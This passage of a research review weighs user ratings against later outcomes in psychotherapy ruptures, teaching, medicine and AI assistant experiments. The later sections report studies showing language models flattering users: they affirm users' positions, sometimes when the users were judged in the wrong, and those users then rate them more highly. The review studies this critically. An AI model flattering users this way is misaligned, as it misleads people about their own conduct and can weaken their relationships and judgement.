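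The estimate for ruptures is also fragile. Babl and colleagues found 27 studies that met their other criteria, but only four reported a correlation between ruptures and outcome. In one of the four, on a treatment program for sex offenders, the correlation was zero. Another, by Gersh and colleagues, followed 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. Coders counted ruptures in three sessions, and the researchers compared the counts with changes on two measures. Negative numbers in the table mean more ruptures went with a worse outcome.

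| Session in which coders counted ruptures | Social functioning, rated by the patient | Borderline symptoms, rated by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| 9 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| 15 | +0.30 | −0.43 |

Patients with more ruptures late in treatment reported getting on better with other people, but their symptoms improved less. Ratings of rupture intensity showed the same pattern. Perhaps some patients had learned to stand up for themselves and practised on the therapist. The result may also be chance, because with 44 patients a correlation of 0.30 is barely distinguishable from zero. Either way, a study that measured only one of these outcomes could have reached the opposite conclusion about late ruptures from a study that measured only the other. Anyone who wants to reward an assistant for users' later welfare also has to choose which outcome to measure.

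The training studies come closer to testing cause and effect, because researchers changed what therapists did. Safran and colleagues found a small benefit over comparison groups (r = 0.15). In the later analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, the estimate was 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.30), which is consistent with anything from slight harm to a moderate benefit. The method of training may matter. In one large project that Safran and colleagues include, therapists' skills got worse in some respects after the training, and most never reached basic competence in the treatment.

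### Why the correlations don't justify provoking a rupture

The most important comparison for deciding whether a rupture is worth provoking is between patients who had a repaired rupture and similar patients who had none. Eubanks, Muran and Safran instead compared repaired ruptures with unrepaired ones. (Drug and Alcohol Findings describes the comparison group as "unresolved ruptures or no ruptures", which would mix two very different groups.) They found that repairing a rupture goes with better outcomes than leaving it, but this doesn't show whether patients with a repaired rupture do better than patients who never had one.

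Even if repaired ruptures did turn out best, provoking one could still leave patients worse off on average. Suppose, for illustration, that patients improve by 10 points on some scale without a rupture, by 12 with a repaired one and by 4 with an unrepaired one. A therapist who provokes ruptures and repairs half of them gets an average improvement of 8 points, 2 fewer than without a rupture. Repaired ruptures would have to bring 16 points for the average to reach 10. Assuming that half are repaired isn't especially pessimistic. Patients in Rubel and colleagues' study considered 49% of the ruptures they reported "not at all" resolved by the end of the session, although therapists may have repaired some of them later.

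Differences between patients could also produce the correlations. *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* (2025) cites evidence that people who struggle more in relationships tend to have weaker alliances and poorer results. Such patients might have more ruptures, find them harder to repair and recover more slowly, even if the ruptures themselves had no effect. Schenk and colleagues describe a study by Strauss and colleagues that fits this account. Patients who went through a rupture and repair improved more, but patients with milder personality problems at the start were also more likely to have a rupture that was repaired.

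Cause and effect may also run the other way. Babl and colleagues point out that patients who aren't improving may be more likely to have trouble with their therapist. Someone who has done the exercises for two months and feels no better has good reason to complain. Similarly, a patient who is already improving may find it easier to forgive a clumsy remark.

Rubel and colleagues avoided one of these problems by comparing each patient's sessions with one another, so stable differences between people couldn't explain the result. After a session with a rupture, patients arrived at the next one with slightly worse symptoms than their symptoms at the rupture session would otherwise have predicted, and they rated the alliance lower. Neither symptoms nor alliance ratings depended detectably on how fully patients felt the rupture had been resolved in the session. But alliance ratings dropped less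 when the therapist had noticed the rupture too.

This study is the best available evidence on what follows a rupture in the short term, and it doesn't support the idea that discomfort helps patients by the next session. It isn't conclusive, because a bad week at work could cause both a tense session and worse symptoms. The study also looked only one session ahead, and some repairs take longer. Repair could also help more in therapies that set out to work on the relationship, which CBT usually doesn't.

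Surprisingly, patients in the same study who on average rated their ruptures as better repaired had worse symptoms. The researchers suggest that people whose ruptures stayed unresolved probably left early, so the patients who remained were partly those who had put up with many ruptures and repairs. Dropouts would skew records of chatbot users in the same way if being challenged drove some people to stop using the product.

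### The case that repair is itself a treatment

Many therapists nonetheless think working through a rupture can change people. Some patients expect a disagreement to end with one side giving in or leaving. When such a patient complains, and the therapist listens, admits a share of the fault and continues the therapy, the patient experiences a disagreement that ends differently, an experience that reassurance and advice can't provide.

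Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose repair work only for some patients, whom a therapist would identify at intake from their relationships outside therapy. For patients with severe interpersonal difficulties (Type A), almost any intervention can turn into a struggle, so repair should be the main treatment. Patients who function fairly well but find it hard to assert themselves or to stay close to others (Type B) would get repair work alongside another therapy when trouble arises. People with mature relationship skills (Type C) don't need it, because they have few ruptures and a simple explanation usually resolves them. On this view, an average over all patients would understate the benefit to those who need repair work most.

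There is some evidence that patients learn from repair as therapy goes on. Schenk and colleagues report that, in an analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, repair was more strongly related to outcome when measured over the whole treatment (r = 0.38) than in early sessions only (r = 0.13). However, patients who are doing well may also repair ruptures more easily. Muran and colleagues introduced therapists to alliance-focused training partway through a 30-session course of CBT. Afterwards, the therapists blamed and directed their patients less, the patients expressed themselves more, and greater expressiveness was associated with better outcomes.

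Safran and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers identified patients in two standard therapies whose treatment seemed likely to fail and offered them a switch. The researchers randomly assigned those who accepted to either a therapy focused on resolving ruptures or the other standard therapy. Patients in the rupture-focused therapy were significantly more likely to stay in treatment. Patients can stay without getting better, but they have to stay for therapy to help.

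Other results fit the theory badly. It predicts that patients with personality disorders will gain most from therapists trained in repair, yet in Eubanks, Muran and Safran's analysis the benefit of training was larger in samples with fewer such patients. In one study, a therapy built around the alliance had almost the same outcomes as two standard therapies for personality disorders (r = 0.02). Schenk and colleagues found in their own sample of adolescents that therapists had tried to resolve as large a share of ruptures with patients who dropped out as with patients who stayed, so trying to repair a rupture evidently isn't enough. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* notes that there is also little evidence on which strategy suits which kind of rupture.

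Zilcha-Mano and Muran acknowledge that nobody has tested their typology directly, which would require trials that assign patients to treatment by type. Their account of how repair helps some people seems plausible. But even for Type A patients, they advise therapists to work with ruptures that arise anyway, so their theory gives no reason to cause extra ones.

### Ruptures between people and chatbots

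*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) compares a chatbot's abrupt safety refusal to a rupture, since a user who has just confided something painful may take it as a rejection. The comparison is a proposal for designers, and the paper presents no evidence on how users fare afterwards.

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, tested language models on 21 scripted conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot. They adapted each conversation from the 3RS manual to contain at least one known kind of rupture. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, named the rupture and wrote the chatbot's next reply. Twenty-two mental health experts judged seven conversations each. The models matched the intended labels more often than the experts did, but the experts rated the models' repairs only moderately effective. The models relied on explicit wording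 in single messages and tried to solve the problem too early, whereas the experts considered the whole conversation and preferred to validate and explore first.

The researchers wrote the signs of rupture into the scripts, so agreeing with a label is easier than noticing a rupture in deployment, where an assistant would first have to suspect that something was wrong. No user responded to the proposed repairs, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

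In *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays a client and another plays the counsellor. The client's trust in the counsellor rises and falls during the conversation, but the counsellor sees only the client's intake form and the dialogue. In one session Marcus, a simulated client who is afraid of going to the cinema alone, can't describe his thoughts when the counsellor asks for them. After another question he says it's probably nothing. The counsellor points out that his answers have become shorter and asks how that part of the conversation felt. Marcus says he felt pushed. The counsellor admits to having kept asking after he said it was hard, and asks what would be more comfortable. They continue to work on the fear, but Marcus is now free to describe it roughly and leave gaps.

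The counsellor keeps the difficult task and changes only how they ask for it, which is probably a better model for an assistant than dropping the subject. Twenty licensed therapists found the simulated ruptures plausible and the repairs largely appropriate. But the simulation can't show that repair benefits anyone, because under its rules a further painful remark turns a small rupture into a major one, and a good repair makes the client less sensitive to the same trigger. An assistant trained on these simulated clients would learn the theory of repair built into the rules, even if that theory is wrong.

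An assistant talking to real users lacks much of what a therapist can rely on. Rubel and colleagues' patients attended 35 sessions on average, so a therapist who handled something badly could return to it the following week. A chatbot user who feels criticized can open a new conversation or switch to another company's app, and the assistant may keep no memory of what went wrong. Some users do feel a bond. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026) notes that alliance scores for chatbots are sometimes comparable to those for face-to-face therapy, but that users may be projecting human qualities onto the software. A high score doesn't guarantee that the relationship would survive a disagreement.

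Withdrawal is also harder to notice in text. According to *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a client who feels misunderstood may become more polite and more compliant. Høgenhaug and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which movement, heart rate and voice helped identify ruptures and repairs. A text assistant can use only the wording and length of the person's replies and whatever it remembers of how they usually write.

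Repair also depends on the person coming back. Suppose a user is worried about a partner's messages, the assistant points out that this is the fifth such question this month, and the user never asks again. The user may have talked to the partner and stopped worrying, or may have found another chatbot that says the partner is just busy. A therapist can call a patient who misses an appointment, but the assistant may have no way to find out what happened.

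## Teaching, medicine and counselling: ratings now against results later

People in teaching, medicine and counselling have been able to compare how someone rated a service with how that person fared afterwards. Universities usually know how students who disliked a course did in the next one, hospitals can check death records, and counselling researchers can contact clients a year later. The relationship between ratings and later results differs a good deal from field to field, and the most famous example of a conflict between them is not the strongest.

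### Students' ratings and what they learned

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to one of two teaching methods. Some attended lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, and others attended active classes, where students work on the material themselves instead of mostly listening. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade students that either method was better. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

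The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* describes follow-up interviews in which some students complained that the active classes felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers thinks a fluent lecture creates a misleading feeling of learning. A developer who trained a tutoring assistant on that feeling would reward smooth explanations over useful exercises.

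Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. In their study, 146 second-year medical students attended a lecture on one day and an interactive session on the other, in random order. The interactive sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) and students' feeling of learning by 0.56 SD. Students with weaker grades accounted for most of the gain in test scores.

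The medical students may have minded the effort less because they had done team-based classes the year before. The exercises were also fairly gentle. Teams discussed each question for a minute or two and then the instructor explained the answer, so students soon found out whether they had got it right.

Smaller or weaker studies fall in between. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) randomized tutorial groups to an active or a conventional workshop and collected questionnaires from 39 students. Students in the active workshop had more knowledge and confidence but didn't rate it more highly. In a larger survey, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The survey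 wasn't randomized, and it links the lower ratings to how instructors ran the activities. Demanding teaching seems to lower ratings in some classrooms but not others, much as raters can prefer skilled challenges to blunt ones.

All these studies cover a single class or course. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy to follow them into later courses. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. In introductory calculus, all students follow the same syllabus and take the same exam. Each professor grades one question on everyone's exam, so a lenient professor can't help their own students. Every student must then take more advanced courses that build on calculus, so those who had a poor first professor can't avoid the consequences by switching subjects.

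Professors with better student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) and worse in the later courses (−0.31). Students' answers about how much they had learned showed the same pattern. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings.

These effects are small. A professor who was one standard deviation better changed a student's results by about 0.05 standard deviations, in calculus or later. Carrell and West didn't observe what the professors did in class, so nobody knows whether the low-rated ones challenged their students more. They suspect that less experienced professors taught closer to the exam, which all professors had seen in advance. Another possibility, less flattering to the low-rated professors, is that students with disappointing calculus grades worked harder in the next course to make up for them.

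The calculus exam was also a poor guide to later results. Professors whose students did best on it tended to rank low on how their students did in later courses, though a more direct estimate was too imprecise to show whether the two were related. A developer could make the same mistake by replacing thumbs-up ratings with a quiz at the end of the conversation, which would be more objective but might still come too early to predict later results.

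### AI help and what people can do without it

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on what happens when people get easy help and then lose it. Online participants worked on a set of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided.

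| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI help | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

People who had lost the assistant also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment the difference (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants who worked alone but kept those who had copied the assistant's answers. The researchers fixed this with a pretest in the second experiment, and the effect shrank by more than half.

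How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. This group later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have cared more, though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

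Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and their main results concern performance rather than ratings. The experiments therefore show that ready answers can leave people less able to manage without help, at least briefly, but not that people rate such answers more highly. Participants also had little reason to learn fractions, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

Students with more at stake often say they don't want to be given the answer. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, 54.9% wrote that an AI tutor should never give it directly. A student can hold that view and still ask for the answer when stuck the night before a deadline. An assistant trained on ratings collected that night would learn to give the answer, while one trained on ratings of how a tutor should behave in general might learn to withhold it.

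Help that makes people work can also improve results without losing much goodwill. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which using GPT-4 during maths practice lowered high school students' later unaided scores, while a version designed to guide them reduced the harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. Researchers randomly assigned classes to use AI tools designed by their own instructors either straight away or a term later. Most instructors had the tools ask students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

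Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), or 0.26 SD when the researchers analysed whole classes. Course evaluations changed little (−0.11 SD, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so they would not have identified the version of the course in which students learned more, but they did not clearly favour the other version either.

Course evaluations don't rate the AI directly. When the researchers asked about the tools themselves, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved their education as said they had made it worse. Fewer than half the students answered, and those who disliked the course may have been less likely to respond. Among the 1,157 who suggested improvements, more than a fifth asked for harder or more varied practice questions. The trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different designs, so it can't show that making students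 work raised the scores.

### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known evidence that pleasing people can hurt them. The researchers followed 36,428 patients for an average of 3.9 years after a national US survey in which they rated their care overall and how well doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. After adjustment for health, income and many other differences, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Satisfied patients also went into hospital more often and spent about 9% more on care.

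Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors keep patients happy by agreeing to tests and drugs that do more harm than good. They add that doctors sometimes have to raise subjects that disturb people, such as drug use, and may be less willing to do so when their pay depends on satisfaction scores.

Fenton and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to doctors. *Satisfied to Death*, a letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), gave methodological reasons why the association between satisfaction and mortality might be spurious. Seriously ill people might depend on their doctors, appreciate them more and die sooner whatever the doctors do. Fenton and colleagues had tried to check this by leaving out patients who had both poor health and several chronic diseases, and the association became stronger.

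The same research group returned to the question with a larger sample in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 people and counted deaths during the two-year survey. When the researchers adjusted only for age, income and similar background factors, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying, but the pattern held only in women, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

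Jerant and colleagues see this as evidence against the explanation that satisfied patients are just sicker, since more adjustment for health should have weakened the association. But the adjustment itself might be responsible, because some people rate everything generously, including their doctors and their own health. If a generous rater and a harsh one both report "good" health, the generous rater may be sicker. Comparing people with equal self-reported health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if every doctor gave excellent care.

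The suggested mechanism hasn't held up well either. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients who shared a primary care doctor, and groups that received more unnecessary care didn't give meaningfully better ratings. This evidence is also correlational, but if unnecessary care doesn't raise satisfaction, it's hard to see how the pursuit of higher ratings could be causing deaths through such care.

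Elsewhere in medicine, better ratings go with better results. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a study by Harvard researchers in which hospitals with better patient ratings had lower death and readmission rates. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review, reports that patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Both comparisons are open to the same kind of objection as Fenton and colleagues' result, because hospitals and patients differ in many ways besides their ratings.

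*Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) compared similar patients who were taken to different hospitals because ambulance companies prefer particular ones. Hospitals that scored two standard deviations higher on a composite of official quality measures had roughly 15% fewer deaths and readmissions. This shows that existing measures can identify good hospitals, but a composite score is not the same as patients' opinions alone.

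The evidence on individual doctors conflicts. The American Marketing Association's *Finding the Right Doctor* (2023) reports that online ratings can direct patients to better physicians. *Does Your Doctor Matter?* (Ginja, Riise and colleagues, 2025) studied patients in Norway who were assigned to family doctors for reasons outside their control, and measured the doctors by how many of their patients later died. The doctors differed substantially, but *Can your doctor save you?*, by the same researchers, concludes that patients can't tell which ones are good.

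There is therefore little medical evidence that satisfaction harms patients, and more that it is an unreliable guide to good care. Doctors can also refuse a request without losing the patient's approval. Fenton and colleagues cite studies in which patients stayed satisfied after a refusal because the doctor had addressed the concern behind the request, although such conversations take longer.

### Planned distress and confrontation

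Exposure therapy causes distress on purpose. A therapist helps patients face what they fear, usually starting with the easier fears, so they can learn that the feared disaster doesn't happen or that they can bear the anxiety. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), patients also practise resisting the rituals, such as repeated checking, that normally bring relief.

Foa, Liebowitz and colleagues (2005) tested this treatment in a trial with 122 adults who had OCD. About 62% of the patients who started exposure and ritual prevention responded to it, compared with 42% on the drug clomipramine and 8% on a placebo pill. Some patients left the exposure treatment early, and 86% of those who finished it responded. A comparison with pills can't show how much of the benefit came from the distress itself rather than from the therapist's attention or the practice.

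The user who keeps asking about a partner's messages may remind a therapist of OCD, because each comforting answer brings relief for about two days before the worry returns. But many people without a disorder also seek reassurance when a relationship feels shaky. An assistant that refused to comfort the user on the assumption that they have OCD would be starting a treatment they hadn't asked for, without a diagnosis.

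Counsellors can also make clients uncomfortable by confronting them. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session "checkup" and randomly assigned them to a directive, confrontational counselling style, a client-centred style or a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later.

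The two therapist styles in the study didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, though people often cite it as proof that confrontation backfires. But clients resisted the confrontational style more, and more resistance predicted worse results at one year. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

The researchers randomized the style of counselling but not how much therapists confronted each client, so therapists may have confronted the clients who were already arguing and least ready to stop drinking. With only 42 participants in three groups, the trial could also have missed a real difference between the styles. The trial is good evidence that confrontation provokes resistance, but weaker evidence that it causes drinking.

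*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes an earlier study with a similar result. Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver the same behavioural treatment for drinking, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking strongly predicted clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82). Nine counsellors are too few for a precise estimate, and counsellors may find it easier to be empathic with clients who are improving. But both studies involve a treatment that asks people to give something up, and neither provides evidence that harshness makes it more effective.

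### What might make discomfort useful

In active classes and exposure therapy, people practise something they want to get better at, and the discomfort comes from the practice. When a counsellor attacks a client for drinking, the client mostly practises defending it. What people practise may explain the results better than how unpleasant the experience is. Waiting two days before asking again would give the worried user practice, but being told they are needy would not. None of these studies tested this idea directly. The closest evidence is the gap between hint-seekers and answer-seekers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where participants chose their own group.

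Giving people a reason for the discomfort has better experimental support, at least for its immediate effects. Woolley and Fishbach (2022) ran five experiments with 2,163 adults, using activities such as taking improvisation classes, writing about difficult emotions and reading opposing political views. They told some participants to seek out discomfort and treat it as a sign of growth. These participants engaged more and felt they had made more progress than those given ordinary instructions. Similarly, Deslauriers and McCarty's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* advises teachers to tell students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning.

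However, a feeling of progress is the kind of judgement that misled the physics students. An explanation could make people more patient with a useless exercise as easily as with a useful one. Rewarding an assistant for persuading users that their discomfort is good for them would be a mistake unless somebody also checked whether it was.

How much an assistant challenges students probably matters too. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI tutor's conversations and edited its messages where necessary. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after this supervised AI tutoring, 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a fixed hint, though the ranges of uncertainty for the two kinds of tutoring overlap. The tutors' most common edit, 44.3% of the total, was to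 change the pace so that the student didn't become exasperated. One tutor said that frustrated students "lost complete interest in the question".

The tutors evidently thought that the AI kept pushing for too long, but the trial didn't compare edited with unedited conversations. Foa and colleagues didn't compare gradual with sudden exposure either. The case for graded challenge therefore rests on the judgement of experienced teachers and therapists. It's sensible for an assistant to follow them, especially because a user who has had enough can leave at once.

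It is less clear whether people have to agree to the discomfort for it to help them. The physics students didn't choose their class, and the active method still taught them more, so people can benefit from hard work they didn't agree to. Exposure therapy depends on consent in practice, because patients do much of the work themselves and can stop coming. Miller and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of respecting clients' choices, because client-centred counselling leaves more of the decision to the client. They found less resistance with that style but no clear difference in drinking.

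A direct test would give two groups the same challenge and ask only one group for permission first. None of these studies did that, so the claim that consent improves later results is an inference. Even if asking makes no difference to the results, there is an ethical reason to do it, because adults are entitled to decline to discuss their checking tonight.

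## Experiments with people who take advice from AI

AI assistants are easier to experiment on than doctors or teachers because researchers can give one language model several sets of instructions, randomly assign people to each version and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Several teams have done this with hundreds or thousands of people, and one team included a version that challenged its users for three weeks.

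These experiments bear on three claims: that a flattering assistant harms people, that a neutral one helps them, and that a challenging one helps them. Researchers can test the first by comparing a flattering assistant with a neutral one. Neutral advice helps only if people who get it do better than people who get no advice from AI. The most useful comparison for a challenging assistant is with a neutral one, because people might do better with a challenging assistant than with a flattering one only because the flattery hurt them.

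### Three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built three assistants from the same version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The sycophantic one had a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) telling it to agree with users and support their views. Such models tend to flatter users even without that instruction, so for the neutral version the researchers had a language model remove any remaining validation from each reply. The challenging version had the neutral version's system prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone and format.

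The researchers count any active affirmation of the user's views as sycophancy, whether or not the user is right. To make affirmation risky, they chose topics in which the user is considering something that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to one of the three assistants or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

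After each session, people with the sycophantic assistant felt better and more understood than people with the neutral or challenging one. They also found the conversation more helpful and more strongly intended to act on the advice. They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging assistant, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. The sycophantic assistant's advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user than the advice from the other two. A developer who trained an assistant on any of these session ratings would therefore reward flattery and arguably worse advice.

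The advantage also lasted. Feeling understood was the only session measure that rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one.

The clearest sign of harm was that people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant (d = 0.26, where d is the difference in standard deviations). A randomly chosen person with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person with the sycophantic one about 57% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

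Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant made friends and family look worse by comparison. People felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic assistant, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. Shorter experiments by the same team fit this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (d = 0.27). The user who worries about a partner's messages might likewise feel no need to discuss them further, and never raise them with the partner.

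The result on social satisfaction needs to be replicated, because the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. It is also hard to tell whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it, because the researchers asked about it during the three weeks, and the group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys.

People who used the sycophantic assistant didn't differ detectably from either of the other groups in affective well-being, meaning how good or bad they generally felt. They also didn't differ detectably from the neutral group in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other people understood them. With around 340 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

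The article compares the challenging and neutral assistants only with the sycophantic one. People rated sessions with both lower than sessions with the sycophantic assistant, but the article doesn't show which of the two they liked more or which did them more good. The longest experiment with a challenging assistant therefore offers no direct evidence yet that challenge helps. The anonymized data are public, so another researcher could compare the challenging and neutral assistants without recruiting anyone.

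### Which assistant people prefer

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, for three turns each. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant. The test statistic in the article implies that 125 people picked one of the other two versions and 102 picked the other, but not which was which. So either about 20% or 25% of people preferred the challenging version, even after such a short trial.

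People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often praised its objectivity. Asking raters only how useful the advice was might therefore favor flattery less than asking which assistant they wanted to keep, although people in the three-week study did find the flattering conversations more helpful. The split between votes for the sycophantic and challenging versions was roughly 70 to 30. That is wider than the 65 to 35 split in the earlier worked example and would produce a larger reward gap.

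Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a newer model's ordinary behaviour with that of three prompted versions, one "objective", one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. They instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful without being contrarian. On a quiz where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

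Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary model scored 4.41 and 4.26. People evidently found the objective assistant less respectful than its prompt told it to be.

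The two sycophantic versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. This may be because the ordinary model already agrees with people as often as they like. On a set of contested questions about language research, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. Disagreeing more than usual, however, seems to lower users' approval of an assistant.

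People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant and in 3.6% of those with the ordinary model. The difference is large, but the overall test across the four versions fell just short of statistical significance. It is also hard to know whether losing confidence did anyone good, because the policy questions had no agreed answer.

In a separate experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised their drafts. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other versions. A language model graded the final emails and gave theirs no higher scores, so the extra work apparently didn't improve them. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, so there may not have been much to improve.

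### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when an assistant takes the user's side in a conflict. They first tested 11 leading models on questions asking for general advice, and found that the models approved of what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models still approved in 51% of cases.

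The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a story from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers, on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with the disapproving ones.

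| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smallest for people's own conflicts, at half a point, perhaps because they already had a firm view of what had happened. That is still sizeable for one conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who got disapproving replies from the AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got affirming ones.

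People nevertheless preferred the affirming replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more willing to return to the assistant for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more. Some described the flattering assistant as objective or fair. If users can't tell that an assistant is flattering them, asking them to rate its honesty won't correct the problem.

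This work, which many people cite as evidence that flattery does harm, compared flattery with challenge. It had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. So the affirming assistant may have made people less willing to apologize, or the disapproving one may have made them more willing.

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people each had a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant about a conflict with another person. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps, then, much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from disapproval. If so, those experiments are some of the better evidence that challenge can change what people intend to do. But the two teams asked different questions,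 and comparing flattery with neutral replies would also show little difference if people take neutral replies as approval.

Intending to apologize doesn't show that a person will be better off later. In the imagined conflicts, an apology was probably right, since the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real ones, nobody established who was at fault, and the disapproving assistant criticized everyone assigned to it, so it may have persuaded some people to apologize for things they had every right to do. The researchers also didn't check later whether anyone had apologized, or how the other person responded.

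### Whether the appeal of warmth lasts

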